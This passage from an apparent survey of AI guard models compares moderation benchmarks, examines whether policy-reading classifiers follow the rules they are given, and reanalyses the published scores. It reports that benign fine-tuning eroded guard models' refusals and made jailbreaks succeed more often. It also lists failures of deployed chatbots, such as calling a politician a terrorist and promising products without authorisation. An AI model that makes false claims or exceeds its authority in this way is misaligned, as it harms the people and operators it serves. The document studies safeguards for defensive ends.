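Automatic labelling can still work well if developers use it narrowly. Lin and colleagues used Perspective only to label prompts as non-toxic when they scored below about 0.04, so they did not have to read 4,668 of the first 7,599. In a trial, this filter missed one of 48 toxic prompts.

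### Tests from the same source as the training data

Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness*, merged 13 datasets, including WildGuardMix, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, into GuardEval, which has 131,708 prompts and 47,291 responses. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on it and tested the resulting guard model, GGuard, on nearly 6,000 held-out items. GGuard reached an F1 of 83 on prompts, compared with 64 for OpenAI's moderation tool and 61 for Llama Guard 3.

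The test data is held-out rather than out-of-distribution, because it comes from the same 13 sources as the training data and follows the same labelling rules. It was described as strictly out-of-distribution after 202 near-duplicates of training items were removed.

GuardEval's labelling rules are hard to guess. When sources disagreed, the researchers counted an item as unsafe if any source did, although they settled some conflicts by a vote between the original label, OpenAI's tool and Llama Guard. GuardEval labels a question about being attracted to one's aunt as unsafe because it is "immoral", and a request for a plan to reconstruct the Taj Mahal as unsafe because it "needs caution". But it labels a request for Jeff Bezos's home address, taken from BeaverTails, as safe, probably because BeaverTails' annotators judged the question together with a harmless answer. WildGuard's F1 is 89 on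 its own test set and 28 on GuardEval, and much of that drop probably comes from differences in how the two datasets define unsafe content.

GGuard's lead is also less impressive than the headline scores suggest. Machlovi and colleagues report that its F1 is 83 for unsafe prompts alone and 78 when averaged over safe and unsafe ones. If the 64 for OpenAI's tool and the 61 for Llama Guard also refer to unsafe prompts alone, a program that flagged everything would score about 75 and beat them both, because roughly 60% of the test prompts are unsafe. On five tests from outside GuardEval, GGuard averaged 78, OpenAI's tool 70 and Llama Guard 66. GGuard's lead over OpenAI's tool shrank from 19 points to 8, and it came first on only two of the five tests.

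More data from more sources does not always help. Fine-tuning the general-purpose model Phi-4 on GuardEval lowered its F1 on WildGuard's prompts from 86 to 71, even though GuardEval contains WildGuard's data. Three other models improved.

Lin and colleagues isolated the effect of the data source by training the same small encoder on different data. It scored 72.1 on half of ToxicChat when trained on the other half, but only 42.7 when trained on six older toxicity datasets combined. Islam and Surdeanu also found gaps of 6 to 20 points between training sources. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) makes such results easier to interpret by listing the WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0 test sets as in-domain and adding tests from other sources.

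The same caution applies to Shieldstral's rise from 61.1 to 84.4. The developers measured it on texts from the same language models that had written the training samples, so part of the gain may come from the similar style. They used texts from different language models for their final test.

### What later fine-tuning does to a guard model

An operator may want to fine-tune a guard model again to adapt it to a field such as medicine or law. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether further fine-tuning could damage a guard model. The researchers fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers. Before and after this fine-tuning, they gave each model 20 harmful prompts and searched the output for words that indicate a refusal.

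| Guard model | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 (2B) | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| WildGuard | 7 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Hossain and colleagues argue that guard models are fragile because they concentrate the difference between harmful and harmless text in a few directions of their activations, which further training can overwrite. When the team penalised changes along those directions during training, Granite Guardian's refusals recovered to 15.

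The measurements are weak evidence for this explanation. The original Llama Guard 3 "refused" only one prompt, which cannot reflect its real ability to detect harm, because a guard model is supposed to write a label such as "unsafe" rather than a refusal. Alpaca contains no such labels, so fine-tuning on it taught the models to answer requests instead of classifying them. After fine-tuning, the distance between Granite Guardian's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts was reported as 0.00. The model may have lost the distinction, but a training run that broke the model could give the same result.

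Experiments on general-purpose models make the risk more plausible. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes two versions of Llama 3 that initially resisted every attack in the test. After the models were fine-tuned on 100 harmless Alpaca samples, attacks succeeded 85.7% of the time against one and 59.6% against the other. Two other recently learned abilities declined far less. However, these models had learned to refuse requests, and a guard model's ability to classify requests may be either more durable or less.

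Guard models seem to retain their performance on familiar prompts much better when the new training data include verdicts. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly updated guard models on new kinds of jailbreak and then tested them on familiar prompts. After the last update, their own small model had a median F1 of 85 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard had 80. Their model's score varied by only about 0.4 points either way during the updates.

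*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial at the security company Sangfor, where a 1.7-billion-parameter guard model went through six rounds of retraining in production and kept its general screening ability. Each round added about 4,000 new samples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new category of harm, every harmless sample was on the same topic as the harmful ones, so the model could not succeed by flagging the topic. An operator can adapt a guard model the same way, and should rerun the original tests afterwards to check that it still catches what it caught before.

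## Judging content against a written policy

A guard model with a fixed taxonomy learns its categories in training, so its developer must retrain it on new labelled data to change what it flags. A policy-reading guard model receives the operator's rules along with each item it judges, and the operator can change what it flags by editing those rules. A cybersecurity tool and a mental health service could then use the same model with different rules. This works only if the model's verdict depends on the rules in its input and not on what it learned about harm in general.

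### What a fixed list leaves out

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran four guard models on the same items from six public test sets, with about 200 items per set, half of them harmful. The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four types of harm, missed most of the harmful items from BeaverTails, which has 14 categories. Across the six sets, ShieldGemma missed an average of 50.2% of harmful items, compared with 34.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 10.9% for WildGuard, although one of the sets came from the same source as WildGuard's training data.

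ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 also wrongly flagged few harmless items (3.8% and 4.8%), compared with an average of 32.9% for six general-purpose models. Lower thresholds would therefore have caught some of the harm they missed, but would probably help least with kinds of harm their developers never included.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDSET-X*, built a much wider test from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law, human resources and social media. They used GPT-4o to help extract over 1,000 rules, then had language models with weak safety training write texts that broke a given rule. The test also includes harmless counterparts on the same topics.

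Guard models that did reasonably well in one field often failed in another. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 between 62 and 66 on the rules of social platforms, but 5.3 on the EU's AI Act and 6.0 on its data protection law. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored 0 on finance, where the smaller Granite Guardian scored 90.4. Half of the items are unsafe, so a program that flagged everything would score about 67. Only six of the 19 guard models scored higher than that in finance.

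Most of these errors are missed violations. On social media rules, the models' average precision was 70% and their average recall was 48%. The misses are unsurprising if the models ran with their default categories, because people who build chatbot filters may not have considered a company's hiring rules.

Developers can add categories to the list with each version. On Instagram's rules, average F1 rose from 29.4 for the first Llama Guard to 60.5 for the fourth, and F1 on misinformation rose from 4.5 to 69.2. Scores on categories already covered did not always improve, and F1 on hate speech fell from 77.7 in the third version to 73.4 in the fourth. An operator who needs a rule not on the list has to wait for the next version or fine-tune the model.

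### Guard models that take the policy as input

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion parameters, reads a policy and reasons about it before giving a verdict. *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* describes a smaller Nvidia model that can do the same or skip the reasoning and answer immediately. Its input contains the user's request, the AI system's response and a policy, which can be as short as a ban on investment advice. Nvidia trained it on Aegis 2.0 and on a dataset for keeping chatbots on topic, so most of its safety training used a single taxonomy. The company warns that accuracy may fall on very specific policies and advises operators to turn reasoning on for complex or novel ones.

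Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, tried to make the model depend on the policy by training it with policies that disagree about the same content, a method they call contradictory example training. A model that had only memorised which texts are bad would give a text the same label under every policy, and so would get some of these examples wrong. They report that their 9-billion-parameter model matched or beat much larger general-purpose models in seven areas of harm, with a response time under 200 milliseconds.

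Even that may be too slow or costly for a platform that checks every message against many rules. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes a faster kind of model, called a decision model, which scores a set of predefined answers and writes no text. PolicyLM, released in October 2026, has 1.7 billion parameters and scores several categories in one pass, fast enough for live chat.

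Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) introduces another decision model, from the company behind CoPE. It answers many policy questions in one pass, whereas Shieldstral needs a pass for each. Because the policy comes before the item and stays the same, the serving software can process a long policy once and reuse the result for every item. When several questions are asked together, the answers can affect one another. Zentropi trained the model to keep them independent, but still suggests asking low-confidence questions again separately before a sensitive decision. On the company's own benchmark of how well models follow a policy, the model scored 0.766, up from 0.634 for the company's previous text model.

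Researchers disagree about which models belong in this group. Chakrabarti and colleagues list ShieldGemma among the models with predefined policies, while *Shieldstral* classifies it as adaptive and Llama Guard 4 as fixed. Operators can edit the category list in Llama Guard's input, but experiments are needed to determine whether an edit changes the verdict.

### Shieldstral on unfamiliar categories

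Shieldstral's developers tested this with a second taxonomy, designed separately from the training one. It has 52 narrow categories in 12 broad classes. None of the narrow categories exactly matches one in the training taxonomy, though 10 of the 12 broad classes have a loose counterpart there. For example, the training taxonomy splits hate into 15 categories, while the test taxonomy splits it into four.

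The generated training data paired one text with several questions, but the test pairs one question with several texts. For example, the correct answer to "Does this text describe any form of deliberate physical harm?" is "yes" for a description of violence and "no" for a description of a kidnapping.

The developers used a validation set to measure the effect of each training stage. The last column below is calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming the answer is "yes" for about 63% of the items, as the published accuracy implies.

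| Stage | Precision | Recall | F1 | "No" items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3B, no safety training | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Public data | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1 | about 8% |
| Public and generated data | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4 | about 51% |
| After merging model versions | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7 | about 13% |

The F1 scores alone make the generated data look more useful than it was. A classifier that flagged every text would score about 77. The version trained only on public data scored below that baseline, and adding the generated data raised F1 to only about seven points above it. The version trained with generated data still wrongly flagged half of the texts from neighbouring categories. Merging the versions' parameters raised F1 by only 4.3 points but cut these false alarms by about three quarters, so most of the ability to tell similar categories apart appeared only in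 the merged model.

On the final test set, the merged Shieldstral model scored 91.3 and gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1. Shieldstral did well for such a small and fast model, given that gpt-oss-safeguard is larger, had a separate policy for each category and reasoned at its highest setting.

Language models wrote the test items, and a different language model checked them. The developers discarded any item on which the checker disagreed with the label, which probably removed many ambiguous texts from the test, as it did from the training data. The categories also don't overlap and each question is one sentence long, whereas real policies have exceptions and real posts can break several rules at once.

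### Deleting the rule that a text breaks

High accuracy on rule-breaking texts is weak evidence that a model applies the policy it is given, because many such texts would look harmful under any policy. *LPG* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers took texts that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy. The correct verdict then changes from unsafe to safe, although the text is the same.

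The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B correctly changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model made for custom policies, did so in only 36%. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) had found their models competitive with leading reasoning models at detecting violations of such policies.

When the researchers removed the whole policy, all three models called almost everything safe, so DynaGuard needs some policy before it will flag much. One explanation is that it learned to flag texts that look harmful whenever it is given a list of rules, with its verdict depending too little on which rules are listed. Some of its apparent errors may be correct, since a text can break a second rule that the researchers left in. But that would affect all three models, and Qwen3-4B with reasoning still changed its verdict more than twice as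 often as DynaGuard.

An operator can use a few dozen labelled items to run this test on any model that reads a policy. Similar tests exist for images and web agents. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) pairs the same image with policies that require different verdicts, and *Towards Policy-Compliant Agents* (2025) checks web agents' behaviour against written policies.

Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested more than 20 general-purpose models on rules that permit some offensive language. They wrote four sets of rules, for news comments, esports chat, shopping reviews and a coding forum, and tested the models on the same 2,000 texts under each set. The rules allow anything they don't explicitly forbid. For example, the shopping rules forbid insults, while the esports rules forbid insults about gender but allow ordinary ones.

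GPT-4.1's precision was 72% under the shopping rules and 51% under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training can override a rule that permits insults. That may be true, but the drop in precision does not show it, because violations are probably much rarer under the esports rules. General insults, the most common violation in the dataset with 591 cases, break the shopping rules but not the esports rules. When violations are rarer, precision falls even if the model wrongly flags the same share of allowed texts. Comparing the false positive rates for permitted insults and other permitted texts would show whether the model flags the insults more often.

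In a separate part of the test, models had to name every violation in a text, and 81% of the unsafe texts had more than one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 79 with each label weighted equally, but 54 with each category weighted equally, because it did worse on rare categories such as drug abuse. On platforms that treat violations differently, a post containing both an insult and a threat of violence may get a mild penalty if the model reports only the insult.

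In these tests, reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average F1 under the four sets of rules from 60 to 65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 57 to 55. It also made both models worse at naming every violation. The large benefit of reasoning for Qwen3-4B in the rule-deletion test may therefore not carry over to other models or tasks.

### A platform's whole policy

The four sets of rules in GMP fit on a page, but the policies of large platforms are thousands of words long. Majumdar and colleagues count 3,014 words for Bluesky and 26,298 for Meta. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, tests models on 4,000 real Bluesky posts, in four groups of 1,000: random posts, posts that Bluesky had labelled, similar posts that it had not labelled, and posts from verified organisations. Two of the researchers labelled each post using Bluesky's categories, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed with a kappa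 of 0.813, far above the 0.50 to 0.55 for WildGuardMix's test set.

The researchers first gave general-purpose models only the names and short definitions of Bluesky's labels, then added the reasons behind the policy, the detailed rules with their exceptions, or both. Bluesky does not publish the instructions it gives its human moderators, so the detailed rules came from Hive, the company whose software applies some of the labels automatically. With these details, the models flagged roughly half as many random posts, and F1 rose by up to 25%. Without exceptions to show what a category excludes, a model seems to have to infer the category's limits from its name, and it sets them too broadly.

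With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 60 on random posts and the open model Gemma 4 had 52. Bluesky's own system scored 22, because it caught only 12% of the unsafe posts. Guard models did much worse than general-purpose models from the same families:

| Model on random posts | Policy | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 11.5% | 9% | 42% | 14 |
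| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 7.5% | 16% | 50% | 24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's | 6.7% | 30% | 83% | 44 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 34.2% | 7% | 96% | 13 |
| Mistral | Bluesky's | 9.7% | 22% | 88% | 35 |

Llama Guard 4 responded to the new policy by flagging fewer posts, and a larger share of its flags were correct. But it still missed half of the unsafe posts, while Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model used for comparison, missed 17%. Scout is also much larger, so fine-tuning on a fixed taxonomy may explain only part of the gap.

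Shieldstral flagged a third of all posts, although only 2.7% were unsafe. Its F1 was 13, compared with 91.3 on its own test, mostly because harm is so rare on Bluesky. With the same recall and false positive rate, it would score about 84 on a balanced set. The comparison with Mistral is more worrying, because Shieldstral wrongly flagged about 32% of the safe posts and Mistral about 8% under the same policy. The difference in recall means little because only 27 posts were unsafe.

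One likely reason is that Shieldstral's developers trained it on short questions, so a 3,000-word policy is unlike its training data. It may then apply a broad notion of harm instead of the policy. It flagged only 7.3% of the posts from verified organisations, which suggests that casual or crude language triggers its flags. A higher threshold might remove many of these false alarms. An operator could also split the policy into short questions, though each would need its own pass.

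A written policy does not always lead to one answer. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes disagreed on whether a post was rude or acceptable. In these cases, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers judged which model had decided better in each disagreement, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.27). An operator who wants consistent verdicts on such posts has to write a more precise rule or supply examples.

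### Rules and past decisions

Majumdar and colleagues also replaced the detailed rules with examples of past decisions. They gave the models ten typical posts for each label and ten safe ones. Gemini 3.5's F1 on random posts was 59, almost the same as with written rules, and Gemma 4's fell from 52 to 47. Gemma also ran more than six times slower, because it had to process the images in the examples for each new post.

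Examples chosen for their similarity to the post under review worked less well and led models to flag too many posts as rude. This may be because the examples all came from posts that Bluesky had labelled, so a harmless joke was shown with the violations most like it but no equally similar harmless posts.

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, retrieved similar decisions of both kinds, violations and harmless texts. They tested two decision models, Jev and Laya, which they call "System One" models after the psychological term for fast, intuitive judgement. On a set of sentences labelled under Facebook's hate speech policy, the models had to pick which of 41 rules a sentence broke, or answer that it broke none. The results for Jev were:

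| What Jev received with each sentence | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All 41 written rules | 29.4% |
| All 41 written rules and five similar past decisions | 51.6% |
| Five past decisions, with the names of the rules only | 50.9% |
| Five past decisions, with those rules written out | 50.8% |

In the last two rows, Jev could choose only among the rules that appeared in the five decisions, or answer "none". Both rows therefore offer the same number of choices and differ only in whether Jev was given the text of the rules. Adding that text did not change the score. Adding past decisions when Jev had all the rules raised the score by 22.2 points. The researchers had shortened the inputs so that Laya could read them too, and with full-length inputs the gain was 16.9 points.

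Laya did not usefully apply the written rules. Given the rules alone, it flagged every sentence that broke one (100% recall), but its overall accuracy of 59.3% implies that it flagged the harmless sentences too. It named the right rule for only 10.4% of the violations. Recall alone is therefore a misleading measure of how well it enforced the policy.

Reddit's rules were harder still. Each community writes its own, and some have little to do with harm. The test pairs a comment that broke a rule with one from the same discussion that did not, so a program that never flags anything scores 50%. Across all the communities, Jev was right 48.4% of the time with the written rules alone and 53.6% with similar past decisions from the same community. GPT-5.2 did only slightly better, at 55.0% from the comment alone and 57.7% with more context. In the six largest communities, which had more past decisions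 to draw on, Jev's accuracy rose from 52.7% to 65.1%.

These results cast doubt on the main promise of policy-reading models, that an operator can write a new rule and enforce it at once. A new rule has no past decisions to use as examples, and when a platform relaxes an old rule, the earlier decisions are misleading examples. Before switching on the new rule, the operator can label a few dozen borderline items under it, use some as examples and keep the rest to check that the model's verdicts change.

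## Accuracy on published English text tests

Developers mostly compare guard models on fixed sets of prompts and responses that annotators have already labelled, without a policy from an operator. Zhu and colleagues used this method to compare GuardReasoner-Omni with other guard models. The text part of their comparison has 12,280 prompts from nine tests and 5,624 responses from five. Most of the items come from seven sources:

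| Test | Prompts | Responses | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | 1,709 | Direct and disguised requests, mostly synthetic, with AI systems' answers |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | none | Real users' prompts to a chatbot demo |
| Aegis 2.0 | 1,928 | 813 | Prompts from existing collections, some with answers |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 | none | Mostly text from the open web, labelled with OpenAI's harm categories |
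| HarmBench | 239 | 602 | Harmful requests, and AI systems' answers to such requests |
| BeaverTails | none | 500 | Answers to questions written to provoke harm |
| SafeRLHF | none | 2,000 | Answers from a dataset for training chatbots on human feedback |

Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, which began as a test of whether AI systems refuse harmful requests, lists 400 items on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm. Because all its prompts are harmful, a guard model cannot raise a false alarm on them. Precision is therefore always 100%, so F1 depends on recall alone, and a program that flags everything scores 100. ShieldGemma-27B's F1 of 59.8 means it caught 102 of the 239 prompts.

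The same is true of three smaller prompt tests in the comparison: SimpleSafetyTests, SORRY-Bench and the part of OR-Bench that the researchers used. The ninth prompt test, XSTest, mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that contain alarming words.

### Scores on prompts

The first and last columns of the table below give the published averages, in which larger tests count for more. The middle column is an average calculated from the published scores on the nine prompt tests, with each test counted equally.

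| Model | Prompt F1 | Prompt F1, tests weighted equally | Response F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 67.7 | 83.0 | 61.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 62.8 | 78.5 | 60.0 |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 71.4 | 72.7 | 60.3 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 77.1 | 88.6 | 74.7 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 80.9 | 87.8 | 76.2 |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 80.8 | 88.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 84.2 | 89.3 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 76.8 | 88.2 | 78.8 |
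| GuardReasoner-Omni (7B) | 82.0 | 89.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni (30B, general-purpose) | 76.9 | 85.8 | 68.8 |

Qwen3Guard's loose setting beats WildGuard by seven points in the first column, where tests with more prompts count for more, and by less than one point in the second, where all tests count equally. The lead is larger in the first column mainly because ToxicChat supplies 41% of the prompts, and Qwen3Guard leads by 16 points on that test. Equal weighting also introduces a bias, because four of the nine tests contain only harmful prompts, so a model can score well on them by flagging freely.

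Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made in partnership with Nvidia, averages scores on WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest with equal weight so that ToxicChat does not dominate. The ToxicChat scores alone may be more useful to operators of public chatbots, since the test's prompts came from real users and are mostly harmless. Those scores range from 43.7 for Llama Guard 4 to 82.0 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in its loose setting.

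A model can score low on ToxicChat even if it can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Qwen3Guard-8B scores 81.4 on that test in its loose setting but 64.1 in its strict one. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard had the best average of the compared models at ranking harmful items above harmless ones, yet a new guard model, LLaDA-Guard, had a higher F1 on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. Qwen3Guard's threshold between safe and unsafe was wrong for those two tests.

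Training data also affects the ranking. Zhu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner-Omni on data from ToxicChat, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard, which also supply 71% of the test prompts. The 7B version beat Llama Guard 3 by 28 points on ToxicChat, but scored 71.7 to Llama Guard 3's 79.0 on OpenAI Moderation, which is not one of its training sources.

### Why responses are a separate task

A guard model has to identify what the user wants when it judges a prompt, and what the AI system supplied when it judges a response. A model that reacts only to the subject of the conversation would wrongly flag a refusal as harmful.

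A filter that checks only prompts can also make the opposite error, missing a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. But a guard model can't always judge the answer alone either, because "Yes, mix them in equal parts" could refer to oil and vinegar or to cleaning products that are dangerous to combine.

WildGuardTest labels both prompts and responses, and every model in the table scored lower on the responses. WildGuard scored 88.7 on prompts and 75.6 on responses, while the general-purpose Qwen3-Omni scored 80.0 and 57.3. Part of the drop may come from the test, since its annotators agreed less often about responses. Harmful responses are also likely to be rarer than harmful prompts where AI systems often refuse, and F1 falls as harmful examples become rarer. The drop is not consistent on Aegis 2.0, where WildGuard scored two points higher on responses than on prompts and Llama Guard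 3 scored almost 12 points lower.

The response averages also depend heavily on SafeRLHF, which supplies 36% of the items. No model scored above 71 on it. Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode scored 70.7, compared with 87.4 on BeaverTails, a dataset from an overlapping group of researchers. These scores alone don't show whether SafeRLHF's answers are harder to judge, have less reliable labels or are less often harmful.

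### Does a larger guard model do better?

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 guard models on 79,331 samples and found only a weak correlation (0.21) between model size and recall. Qwen3Guard, with 4 billion parameters, had the highest recall at 84.0%. Recall was 33.3% for the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 and 24.9% for OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard.

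Fourteen models are too few to settle the question. This result is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The models also come from different companies and use different definitions of harm, so size is only one of many differences between them.

Comparing sizes within a family avoids most of that problem. In Zhu and colleagues' results, the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3Guard were less than half a point apart on both prompts and responses, as were the 3B and 8B versions of GuardReasoner. The smaller GuardReasoner-Omni beat the larger one by almost two points on prompts. ShieldGemma was a partial exception, since its 27B version scored four points higher than its 9B version on responses. Within this range of sizes, extra parameters seem to add little accuracy on these tests.

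The choice of foundation model may matter more. *TRACE* (2026) reports that guard models built on Qwen generally detect more unsafe content than similar-sized ones built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. However, these guard models also differ in training data and age, and GuardReasoner-8B, built on Llama, scores about the same as YuFeng-XGuard, built on Qwen.

The ranking by Harsh and colleagues is less useful for choosing a chatbot filter than its sample size suggests. About 85% of the samples, including all the safe ones, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from web pages. The researchers labelled an opening unsafe if any of seven scores from Perspective, the older toxicity scorer, was above 0.5. The test therefore mostly measures whether a guard model agrees with Perspective about fragments of web text. Moving the cut-off between 0.3 and 0.7 barely changed the order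 of the top models, but this does not test whether Perspective's scores were the right standard.

Llama Guard 4's results fit this explanation. The model caught 81% of the violent items but only 12% of the profanity, which is not one of its hazard categories. A keyword filter should find swearing especially easy to catch, so the low profanity score counts against Harsh and colleagues' suggestion that the model relies on keywords. EthicalEye, a much smaller classifier, showed the reverse pattern, catching 92% of the profanity and 19% of the violence.

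They also ranked the models by recall, arguing that a missed harm is worse than a false alarm. A program that flags everything would rank first by that measure, and would score about 71 on F1, higher than eight of the 14 models. Qwen3Guard ranked first, but its published recall and precision imply that it flagged 46% of the safe samples. It would have ranked tenth if its "controversial" label had not been counted as unsafe. It caught 84 of the 154 requests from StrongREJECT, a set of prompts that an AI system should refuse, while each of the next four models caught all 154.

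### Guard models against general-purpose models

Qwen3-Omni, the general-purpose model in the table, almost matches WildGuard on prompts and trails it by six points on responses. Zhu and colleagues gave Qwen3-Omni only a short instruction to label the prompt and the response as harmful or not, without defining harm. The guard models had learned a definition in training, so including one in the instruction might have narrowed the gap.

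Size seems to matter more for general-purpose models. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), which also covers images, sound and video, general-purpose models are two of the top three moderators. Their overall scores rise from 32.3 for a model with 3 billion parameters to 91.9 for one with 311 billion. A large model may already have learned enough about what counts as harmful from its general training to do without the fine-tuning that a small one may need.

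General-purpose models can make very different errors. Hu gives the example of a statement, containing no slur, that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B flagged it, but OLMo-2-7B, which raises few false alarms, did not.

### Failures of deployed systems

The standard tests contain harms that their designers chose to include. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, started instead from failures that had already happened. They reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and kept 68 conversations in which a deployed chatbot did something that could hurt the organisation running it. For each one they made a corrected version by rewriting only the AI system's messages. They then ran ten moderation systems on both versions, and three general-purpose models for comparison:

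| System | Failures caught, of 68 | Corrected versions flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| LangchainEval | 47 | 8 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 17 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 | 19 |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 12 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o (general-purpose) | 61 | 5 |
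| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (general-purpose) | 60 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (general-purpose) | 51 | 2 |

Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma caught between 35% and 50% of the failures. By contrast, Llama Guard 3 caught 234 of the 239 harmful prompts in HarmBench. LLM Guard, which combines several models and hand-written checks, caught the most failures of the ten systems but also flagged half of the corrected conversations. LangchainEval, which puts the question to a general-purpose model, raised fewer false alarms.

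Many of the failures were not the kinds of harm that these systems are designed to detect. More than a third involved false or invented information. In one case, Meta's chatbot BlenderBot called the Dutch politician Marietje Schaake a terrorist. To flag this, even a guard model with a rule against defamation would need information showing that the claim was false. Granite Guardian can compare an answer with source documents, but only if the operator supplies them.

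Other failures would count as harmless under almost any list of harm categories. A chatbot might promise a free product without authorisation, criticise the company that runs it, or end a conversation while the customer still has questions. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute 76% of the incidents to flaws in the model and 15% to deliberate abuse, so better detection of jailbreaks would not have prevented most of them.

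The general-purpose models had two advantages in this test. Le Jeune and colleagues gave them the whole conversation and RealHarm's own list of ten hazards, including misinformation and brand damage. Most of the moderation systems used their own categories and received only a single message or the last exchange. The results therefore reflect the relevant policy and full context at least as much as the use of a general-purpose model. A fairer comparison would give the same list and conversations to a guard model that accepts both.

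The scoring also favoured systems that check messages one at a time. A failure counted as caught if any message, including the user's, triggered the system, but in the corrected versions the researchers checked only the AI system's messages. A system that reacted to a user's rude question could therefore get credit for catching the failure, without the same reaction counting as a false alarm in the corrected version.

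RealHarm contains 68 failures, so a difference of a few conversations between two systems means little, and Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating it as a quantitative benchmark. They included only publicly reported incidents, which tend to be the embarrassing ones. An operator can build a similar test from its own complaints and support logs, which also include failures that never reached the news.

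## Newly written prompts and reliance on surface cues

Anyone who trains a guard model can download the published test prompts. If some of those prompts, or close copies, end up in the training data, a high score may reflect memorisation rather than the ability to recognise harm. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, checked for this by writing new prompts and giving them to ten guard models alongside published ones.

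The test has 1,445 prompts, 1,300 of which come from published collections. These include jailbreaks that people shared online, direct requests for harmful help and ordinary questions to a chatbot. Young wrote the other 145. Most of them avoid openly harmful language and present the request as part of a job, a research project or a customer complaint.

Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of Granite Guardian 3.2, which has 5 billion parameters, fell by 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that published tests may overstate accuracy because of contamination (test items in the training data), and argues that operators should judge guard models mainly by how well they generalise.

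### How much of the drop is real

About 500 of the 1,300 published prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A program that never flagged anything would therefore score 38% on the published set and 7% on the new one, a drop of 32 points even though it treats every prompt the same.

Young's figures make it possible to remove this effect by comparing only the harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B, for example, classified 36 of the 145 new prompts correctly. Up to 10 of those 36 could have been harmless, so it caught between 26 and 36 of the 135 harmful ones, or 19% to 27%. It caught 204 harmful prompts in the whole test, which leaves 168 to 178 of the 800 published ones, or 21% to 22%. It therefore did about equally badly on both sets, and its reported gap of 26 points is mostly due to their different proportions of harmful and harmless prompts.

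The last two columns below come from the same calculation. They are ranges because the published figures do not separate out the ten harmless new prompts.

| Model | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, published | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
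| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
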